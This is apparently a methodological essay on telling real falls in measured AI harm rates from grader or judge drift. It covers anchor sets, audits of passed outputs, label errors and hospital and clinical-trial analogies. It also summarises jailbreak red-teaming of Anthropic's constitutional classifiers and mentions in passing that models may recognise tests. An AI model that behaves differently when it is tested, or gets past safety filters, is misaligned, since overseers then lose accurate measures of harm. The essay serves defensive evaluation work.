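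The stricter prompt is a harder test because it also affects the main monitor. With a guard window of only 50 responses, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers. Lengthening the window to 300 responses reduced these errors to 10, and the only drawback was a longer wait for a verdict. Quality had also fallen in half of the 120 runs, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there too, reasoning that nobody can trust the main monitor after the judge has changed. A "judge" verdict therefore doesn't mean that the product is unchanged.

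Li compared the anchor monitor with a rolling significance test, described as the usual industry practice. The rolling test checks recent gaps at the 5% level after every new score. Among streams in which nothing changed, it raised false alarms in 75% of the assistant-answer streams and 67% of the summary streams, compared with 3% of each for the anchor monitor. A developer who checks a weekly chart would get fewer false alarms because they look far less often, but even 52 independent tests a year at the 5% level would produce between two and three false alarms on average.

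### Why the direction of the change matters

Li's main monitor detects only drops in quality, while the anchor monitor detects changes in either direction. A more lenient judge raises the quality scores, so it can't set off the main monitor. Li acknowledges that this is partly why the method never attributed the effect of the version change to the product. So the runs with the stricter prompt are the real test of whether the method can tell the two causes apart.

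Li's main monitor detects only falls in quality, which correspond to rises in harm. If a developer copied the design unchanged, the main monitor would miss drops in the harm rate, including those a lenient grader produces. Adding a monitor for falling harm fixes this, but a lenient grader could then trigger it before the anchor monitor responds, as the stricter prompt did in Li's runs. The guard window should help here too, although Li didn't test a real improvement or a main monitor designed to detect one. The 10% limit on false "judge" verdicts would still hold, because an improvement in the model can't affect the anchors.

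Anchors also need to be chosen more carefully when harm is rare. With 100 harmful anchors, a fall in the grader's sensitivity from 90% to 60% removes about 30 flags and is easy to see. But the rise in specificity from 98.5% to 99.5% that lowered Grader A's rate so sharply removes only one flag, on average, from 100 acceptable anchors. To detect that rise, the developer would need thousands of acceptable anchors, or a smaller number of borderline ones.

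Most of these don't need human labels. The labels are fixed, so a shift in the average gap between them and the grader's scores is a shift in the scores, and the developer can also detect that shift on unlabelled outputs. The developer does need labels to tell whether the change made the grader better or worse.

Li warns that anchors can go out of date if people's standards change, and that a pooled set is slow to reveal a change in the judge that affects only one topic. Similarly, an anchor set from last year contains no examples of a new kind of attack.

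### What re-grading and anchors miss

Neither test can detect that a new model's harmful outputs are of a kind the grader has always missed. Suppose the true harm rate is 2% before and after retraining, and the grader raises no false alarms. It catches 90% of the old model's harmful outputs but only 40% of the new model's, so the measured rate falls from 1.8% to 0.8%. The grader hasn't changed, so it gives the old outputs and the anchors the same verdicts as before. Crossed re-grading would attribute the whole fall to the outputs, and the developer might conclude that the model had become safer.

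*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for this situation too, because a fixed judge can agree less with people when the cases it grades change. Li's anchors detect only changes in the judge itself.

The remedy is an audit in which people read a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed as acceptable. Lawyers do something similar after a computer search has sorted documents into relevant and irrelevant. The court opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* defines "elusion" as the fraction of documents set aside as irrelevant that are in fact relevant. Lawyers can estimate it by reviewing a random sample of the rejected documents.

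In the example, about 0.2% of the old model's passed outputs are harmful, compared with 1.2% of the new model's. An audit of 3,000 passed outputs from each would find about 6 harmful ones from the old model and 36 from the new. Adding the harmful outputs the grader missed to the 0.8% it flagged gives the new model a true harm rate of about 2% (95% interval roughly 1.7% to 2.4%), so the apparent improvement disappears.

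Auditing both periods matters because 36 misses could be normal for this grader. The people who label the outputs should see the two samples mixed, without knowing which model wrote each output. Otherwise, a change in their standards could look like a change in the model.

### How many passed outputs to read

The more outputs an audit checks without finding harm, the stronger the evidence that harm is rare. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for complications they haven't seen. After n patients without a complication, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. If an audit of 3,000 passed outputs finds no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate among passed outputs is about 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no harm in 3,000 outputs would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%.

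If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen outputs that the grader didn't flag and find no harm, they can be about 95% confident that at most 0.1% of unflagged outputs are harmful. That limit is reassuring when the grader flags 0.9% of outputs and all the flags are correct, because the grader must then catch at least about 90% of the harmful outputs. If it flags only 0.05%, it could still be missing twice as many harmful outputs as it catches. Reading 3,000 outputs at two minutes each takes 100 hours, and lowering the limit to 0.01% would require reading 30,000.

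The rule also assumes that the readers notice every harmful output and that the outputs are independent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that anyone reporting zero events must also consider how thorough the search was. If readers catch 80% of harmful outputs, finding none in 3,000 puts the limit at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. Hiding known harmful outputs in the audit, as factories do with defective parts, measures what share the readers catch.

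### Reading the riskier outputs first

Most passed outputs are harmless, so a developer can save labour by reading a larger share of those that look risky. Suppose a second grader rates 5% of the passed outputs as risky. One in five of these is harmful, as is one in 500 of the rest, so about 1.19% of all passed outputs are harmful. If people read 1,500 from each group, they will find about 300 harmful outputs among the risky ones and 3 among the others. About 10% of the outputs they read will be harmful, but weighting each group by its real size gives the correct 1.19%. The estimate from these 3,000 outputs is about as precise as one from 8,000 chosen at random.

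Pinterest's sampling works on this principle. Dobi and colleagues make posts with more views and higher risk scores more likely to be selected, then weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. A small constant in the formula gives even posts with very low scores some chance of selection. The system also flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted posts. In the example above, one extra find in the low-risk group would move the estimate 19 times as much as one in the risky group.

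Targeted sampling is less effective when the developer is looking for unfamiliar harm. If no grader detects a new kind of harm, most of the harmful outputs will be in the low-risk group. Finding no harm in 1,500 outputs from that group puts an upper limit of 0.2% on its harm rate, twice the limit from finding none in 3,000 random outputs. If the risk score comes from the grader itself or a closely related model, it may also miss the same harms as the grader.

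Some labels should go to flagged outputs, to count false positives. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a small pilot audit to decide how to divide labels between flagged and unflagged outputs. In a pilot of 350 LinkedIn records labeled by a Qwen model, the audit found 62 misses and 8 false positives. Misses caused an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, so the next labels should go to unflagged records. But small pilots can be misleading. In a simulation where misses caused 12% of the bias, their estimated share was 45% with 400 labels and 21% with 1,500. After a sharp drop, the developer can often read every flagged output instead of deciding how to divide the labels, since a rate of 0.9% means only 36 flagged outputs in a sample of 4,000.

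### When the human labels are wrong

Human labels contain errors too, and these matter most when harm is rare. If readers wrongly call 0.5% of acceptable outputs harmful, an audit of 3,000 outputs will wrongly flag about 15, more than twice the six truly harmful outputs found in the old model's sample.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an initial comparison in which its grader missed 74 responses that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Reviewers relabelled them without seeing the earlier verdicts. They confirmed 58 and reclassified 16, so about a fifth of the apparent misses were probably mistakes by the first labellers.

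The reviewers looked only at responses on which the grader and the first labeller had disagreed, including ten apparent false alarms. Rechecking only disagreements can make the grader seem more accurate but never less, because it misses cases in which both were wrong. A developer should have a second person read every output that the first reader called harmful and a random sample of the others. A third reader can decide when the two disagree. Pinterest uses a majority vote of three people when it checks a new labeller, and won't launch the measurement until the labeller's bias is within set limits.

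### Retraining a grader

Factories retrain inspectors whose judgments have drifted, and developers can do the same with graders. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly routine at Netflix. A language model writes short explanations of why a member might like a film or series, and separate judges check them against three required criteria. The system sends a failing explanation back for revision up to three times, then drops it if it still fails.

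Each week, people label about 300 explanations, including some that passed at once, some that passed after revision and some that the system dropped. The sample contains a larger share of newer titles, where the judges are most likely to make mistakes. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority decides the correct label.

Netflix scores the judge and every human rater against the majority labels. The judge triggers an alert if its score is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. Suppose three raters catch 90%, 85% and 80% of the bad explanations. Their average is 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the judge has to catch at least 75% to avoid an alert. Because this threshold depends on the raters' scores, it allows for weeks with difficult examples. But if the raters catch 95%, 85% and 60%, the threshold falls to about 44%, and a poor judge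 could pass because one rater did badly that week.

An alert starts a re-tuning process similar to a training session for inspectors. Another language model analyzes the judge's mistakes, as well as cases where the judge correctly rejected an explanation but gave a different reason from the human raters. It then proposes a clearer rubric. A person must approve the new rubric, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.

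During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judge never fell below the required level, so the automatic re-tuning never ran. In the weekly reading, reviewers still found recurring problems that the agreement scores didn't reveal, such as comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural backgrounds. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for human raters and re-tune the judge to match. The test is good evidence that regular human reading helps, but it doesn't show whether automatic re-tuning works in live use.

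A weekly sample of 300 would also be too small to detect rare harms reliably. If 0.1% of passed outputs were harmful, about three in four weekly samples would contain none, even if all 300 outputs came from the passed group.

NCES set a stricter rule for its human scorers. According to its technical documentation page *t statistics*, scorers had to stop if their average on re-scored answers differed from the earlier average by more than 1.5 standard errors. They usually discussed examples or had more training before they resumed. With large samples, scorers whose standard hadn't changed would still fail this check about 15% of the time. That false-alarm rate is reasonable when a pause does little harm and a wrong standard would affect thousands of marks.

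Retraining a grader with a new rubric can itself cause a false drop. *PromptOps* warns that a revision that fixes known mistakes can introduce errors in cases the grader used to handle well. Before using the new grader, the developer should run it on the anchor set and on several weeks of stored outputs. The developer can then use the re-graded weeks to set a centre line for the new chart.

### A checklist for a point below the limit

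A developer should run the easiest checks first and keep looking after finding one cause, because the grader, the traffic and the model may all have changed in the same week.

1. **Check the limit.** Recalculate it with the real sample size, allowing for related outputs and for the variation in past weeks. If the point is no longer below the limit, wait for more data.
2. **Check the records.** Compare the number of logged outputs with an independent count for each product and conversation length. Count the outputs that the grader refused to judge and the verdicts that the parser couldn't read.
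3. **List what changed.** Write down the dates of any changes to the model, grader, rubric, threshold, filters, test prompts and testers. An empty list doesn't rule out an unannounced change by a provider.
4. **Re-grade old outputs.** Run the current grader on a random sample from before the drop and look at the anchor results. If the grader has changed, re-grade the stored weeks and start a new chart.
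5. **Check what went into the sample.** For live traffic, apply the new harm rates to the old mix of users and topics, and include blocked conversations. For a fixed test, run the old and new models on fresh prompts and on realistic versions of the old ones.
6. **Audit passed outputs.** Have people read random samples from before and after the drop without knowing which is which. If the extra misses roughly equal the missing flags, the true harm rate hasn't fallen.
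7. **Look for the same change elsewhere.** Compare the result with a measurement that uses different data and, if possible, a different grader. In August 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. A disagreement like that calls for further investigation. User reports are a poor substitute, since at Pinterest they correlated only weakly with the measured rate.
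8. **Lower the centre line last.** Do this only if the drop survives the earlier checks and lasts for several weeks, and repeat the audit in that time. Otherwise a faulty grader could set the new baseline.

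## How often a sudden drop is real

Running every check takes time, so a developer has to judge early on how likely a drop is to be real. Montgomery says that low points on factory charts more often come from inspection errors than from real improvement. But nobody seems to have published a count of investigated low points, so his claim rests on experience. Medicine comes closer to having such a count, because hospitals and drug companies routinely follow up unusual figures.

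### Counts from hospitals and clinical trials

Imperial College London alerts English hospitals when unusually many of their patients with a particular condition die. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, examined 154 alerts that the national regulator had asked hospitals to investigate. The hospitals attributed 14% of these alerts solely to coding errors in patients' records, and found coding problems in half. They found care that could be improved in 69%, but thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25%. The 69% probably overstates how many alerts poor care caused, since anyone who reads two dozen patients' notes is likely to find something to improve.

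These counts cover bad results, so they can't be used directly to predict the causes of good ones. Faults that raise a death rate may be more or less common than faults that hide infections.

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) compares hospitals' rates of infection after surgery, and it notifies hospitals with unusually low rates and offers them training. Its *Quality and methodology information for surgical site infections surveillance in NHS hospitals* (2024) describes such rates as a possible sign that staff are missing infections. According to UKHSA's *Surveillance of surgical site infections in NHS hospitals in England*, five providers had unusually low rates for bone and joint operations in 2024–25. The agency mentions both missed cases and exceptional care as possible reasons, but doesn't say which applied to any of the five. Some may just have been lucky, because up to one in 40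 ordinary providers would fall below the agency's lower limit by chance.

The agency has good reason to be suspicious. Judith Tanner surveyed 106 English hospital trusts and found that the infection rate for knee replacements was 4.1% at trusts with good follow-up after discharge and 1.5% at trusts with poor follow-up. Trusts with poor follow-up were probably missing infections that appeared after patients went home. *Long-term trends in surgical site infection after elective groin hernia repair* reports that most infections appeared after discharge, so a hospital that counted only inpatients would have missed the majority. If follow-up explains all of the difference Tanner found, a trust whose follow-up went from good to poor would see its reported infection rate fall by nearly two-thirds.

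Clinical trials provide the nearest thing to a count of how often a sudden drop is real. Each hospital or clinic in a trial must report adverse events, meaning any medical problems its patients have, and monitors flag sites that report unusually many or few. *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2022) followed 73 flagged sites. After monitors contacted the staff, reporting rates at 58 of the sites (79.5%) moved towards the trial's average.

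In most cases the monitors could not confirm any fault, so the study does not show that most odd readings came from faulty reporting. Sites with extreme figures also tend to move back towards the average without intervention, and the study had no comparison group to show how much of the change this explains. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the monitoring software.

One of their cases is much more convincing, because the evidence comes from the period of the low reading itself. A site had reported no adverse events in 16 patient visits, where the trial's average would have given about 13. After retraining, the staff began to report events, including some that had started before the alert, so the count of zero was false.

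How many low readings are false also depends on how common under-reporting is. Koneswarakantha, Adyanthaya and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting*, tested a program that flags sites with suspiciously few events. The researchers knew which sites under-reported in two simulated trials, and the program's detection rates imply these counts.

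| | Large trial | Medium-sized trial |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 490 | 172 |
| Sites that under-reported | 80 | 9 |
| Under-reporting sites flagged | 70 | 8 |
| Other sites flagged | 61 | 66 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 53% | 11% |

In the large trial, a flagged site was slightly more likely than not to be under-reporting. In the medium-sized trial, about eight out of nine flagged sites had reported properly, and their figures were low because of chance or regional differences. The medium-sized trial had fewer under-reporting sites, and its flagging threshold produced more false alarms. Whether most flagged sites are under-reporting can therefore differ between settings that use the same program.

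### Large drops with before-and-after figures

The main argument against applying the factory warning to AI is that models change in discrete releases. A developer can switch on a new safeguard and prevent most of one kind of harm the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported drops that were probably real.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that screen what users send and what the model writes, using written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran an automated test with attempts to extract information about chemical weapons, including new kinds of attack. The share of attempts that got through was 86% without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. Both figures come from the same test, so a change of grader between two dates can't explain the drop.

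Anthropic also invited 405 participants to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that worked across ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but none got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. A language model graded the answers against lists of expected details. The participants attacked an earlier prototype that refused far more requests, so their failure supports the general approach but not the 95% figure.

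The evidence for the next improvement is weaker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how many attacks got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 0.01871 such attacks per thousand queries against the older classifiers and 0.00505 against the final system, a fall of 73%. Language models again did the grading. But Anthropic changed the questions and the payments to testers between some of the tests, and the older classifiers guarded a different Claude model.

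The counts are also small. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the first of its replacements. If both systems were equally secure, a difference at least that large in the new system's favour would occur about a quarter of the time. Testers in the paid programme found no attack that got a later version to answer every question in nearly full detail, but expert testers outside the programme did. The new systems may well be better, and the final one flags much less of the ordinary traffic, but the 73% is only a rough estimate of the improvement.

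In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, and reported that unsatisfactory responses to people in distress fell by 65% to 80% in live traffic. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| | Failing responses in automated tests | Reduction in live traffic | Reduction found by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 65% | 39% |
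| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 3% | 80% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October model with the August version on automated tests graded by language models. Two of the tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, were new. OpenAI also ran them on the August model, so the before and after figures come from the same tests.

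But OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A different model of equal quality would probably have other weaknesses and score better than the August model. On an older test about self-harm instructions, failing responses fell from 19.5% to 11%, a large improvement but much smaller than the fall from 73% to 8%.

The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that the improvement was real, since they don't depend on an automated grader. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses and found fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o in every category. They didn't compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so their percentages can't confirm the size of the other reductions. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The live-traffic figures are the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI was adding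 other safeguards and sending some sensitive conversations to safer models in the same period, and its announcement gives no details of how it graded live conversations.

These cases show that large, real drops happen, but not how common they are, because developers are more likely to publish results about a successful safeguard than about a drop that turned out to be a grading error.

### Why false drops may still be common

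Developers also often change their tests or graders when they release a model. OpenAI introduced two new tests with its October model, and Anthropic changed its graders for the Opus 4.8 system card. OpenAI also ran its new tests on the August model, so readers could compare the two models on the same tests.

Good news also gets less scrutiny, sometimes as a matter of policy. Queensland, Australia, charts outcomes such as deaths and readmissions for each hospital. Under Queensland Health's *Variable life adjusted display and other national patient safety indicators guideline* (2024), a hospital must review the most serious worse-than-expected results and respond within 30 days. It doesn't have to review better-than-expected results, however extreme. Similarly, *A comparison of National Healthcare Safety Network surveillance definitions to physician review* reports that infections missed by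 the official American definitions get less attention in hospitals' daily work. The definitions missed 14% of the bloodstream infections that physicians identified.

Less scrutiny leaves more false drops in the records, though it doesn't make them occur more often. Suppose a developer's grader causes ten false rises and ten false drops over several years. If staff investigate nine of the rises and only two of the drops, and correct every error they find, the records will still contain one false rise and eight false drops. Anyone who studies the old charts will find that many apparent improvements were errors. The same habit of investigating rises more than drops helps explain why counts exist for high death rates and not for low ones.

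### Working out the odds

Whether a sudden drop is more likely to come from a real improvement or a grader change depends on how often each occurs. The probabilities here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that in a week without a release, the chance of a large real drop is 1 in 500, and the chance of a grader change that lowers the rate as much is 1 in 100. If a large drop appears, the odds are 5 to 1 that the grader change caused it. In a release week, suppose the chances are 1 in 5 for a real drop and 1 in 10 for a grader change. The odds are then 2 to 1 that the drop is real.

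Anchor outputs, which the grader re-scores at intervals, can shift these odds. Suppose their scores stay the same 95% of the time when the grader hasn't changed and 10% of the time when it has. Unchanged scores then multiply the odds of a real improvement by 95/10, or 9.5. If the scores move, which happens 90% of the time with a changed grader and 5% with an unchanged one, the odds of a grader change are multiplied by 18.

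| | Before looking at the anchors | Anchors still | Anchors moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week without a release | 5 to 1 for the grader | 1.9 to 1 for improvement | 90 to 1 for the grader |
| Release week | 2 to 1 for improvement | 19 to 1 for improvement | 9 to 1 for the grader |

In a week without a release, there is about a one in three chance that the grader caused the drop, even if the anchor scores haven't changed. This estimate is sensitive to the assumptions. If large grader changes happened in one ordinary week in 53, or about once a year, unchanged anchor scores would only bring the odds that the grader was the cause to even. A small anchor set might not help at all. If it missed changes as often as Li's set of 50 did, the odds would be almost 5 to 1 that the grader caused the drop, even with unchanged anchor scores.

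By the same figures, Montgomery's "more often" would hold over a whole year if a developer made fewer than about four releases. With two releases, the developer would expect 0.5 large real drops and 0.7 false ones caused by the grader. With ten, it would expect about 2.1 real drops and 1.4 false ones. The warning therefore suits a model that rarely changes better than one that is frequently retrained.

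This comparison assumes that only one of the two causes is present, which is least safe in a release week. If real improvements and grader changes occur independently, they will sometimes coincide. In that case, if the anchors have moved, there is a 27% chance that the model really improved, compared with 10% in the simple calculation.

The comparison also leaves out chance, missing records, new filters, stale prompts, models that recognise tests, and changes in who uses the product. The last of these can be common. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* charted the death rate that New York State hospitals should expect from heart bypass surgery, given how ill their patients were. Of 12 signals on those charts, 11 showed the expected rate falling. Those hospitals' actual death rates could have fallen without any improvement in surgery.

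None of these causes moves the anchors, so still anchors make each of them more likely, as well as a real improvement. Suppose a week without a release also has a 1 in 200 chance of a change in users that lowers the rate as much. If the anchors stay still, the probability that the model improved is then 25%, compared with 66% in the two-way comparison between grader error and real improvement. In a release week, the most worrying cause left out of that comparison is a new model whose harmful outputs the unchanged grader tends to miss. Ruling it out requires an audit of outputs the grader passed.

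### The cost of each mistake

How sure a developer needs to be that a drop is real depends on what it plans to do. Believing a false drop is most harmful when it leads the developer to remove a protection, such as a filter or a team of human reviewers. Harm then increases while the chart still shows a drop, and a grader that misses harm will also miss much of the increase. A false drop may also lead the developer to keep using a training method that didn't work.

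Checking a drop that turns out to be real usually takes some staff time and causes a delay. In medicine, English hospitals that reviewed patients' notes after a death-rate alert typically took a year to finish, according to Cecil and colleagues. Such long delays make Queensland's decision to skip reviews of good results easier to understand. Re-grading stored outputs and auditing those that passed is far quicker, so AI developers have less reason to skip the checks.

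Suppose that removing a filter because of a false drop would do 20 times as much damage as keeping it a little longer than necessary. The developer should remove it only if the odds of a real improvement are better than 20 to 1. No case in the table reaches that level, but a release week with still anchors comes close at 19 to 1. If an audit in that week gives a result that is five times as likely after a real improvement as after a false drop, the odds rise to 95 to 1. In a week without a release, the same result would raise the odds only to 9.5 to 1, so the filter should stay.

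Waiting to confirm that a drop is real can also do harm. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If an update really improves the responses in those conversations, waiting several weeks for certainty leaves many people with the worse version. If the drop is false and the update makes no difference, launching it early does little harm. A developer could reasonably launch such an update even if the drop is as likely to be false as real, provided that it has checked for new harms and keeps its existing safeguards in place.
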